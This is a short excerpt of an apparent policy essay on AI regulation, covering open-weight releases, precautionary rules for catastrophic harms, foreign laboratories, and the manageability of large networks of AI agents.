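Once a provider publishes a model's weights, the safeguards that safety-critical regulation applies after approval no longer work. This problem has no good solution, so a provider that plans to publish weights should meet a higher standard than one that can still switch its model off. AI could also cause a catastrophe without warning, so for at least the worst harms, regulators have to rely on precaution rather than learn from experience as aviation did.

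A government can hold companies in its own market to account, but it cannot control what a foreign laboratory builds. Rules for providers also leave harms that depend on context, such as phishing, to other defenses, such as email scanners. Cost limits how many companies the rules should cover. Large networks of fast AI agents may be a more serious obstacle to this approach if they turn out to be as unmanageable as Perrow's normal accident theory would suggest. A regulator that took this possibility seriously would need the power to refuse permission for such a network.

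The lack of a stated purpose and the insider threat change only the form of the regulatory model. A provider can make a separate safety case for each use, and can borrow more from reactor security than from calculations of how often pumps fail.
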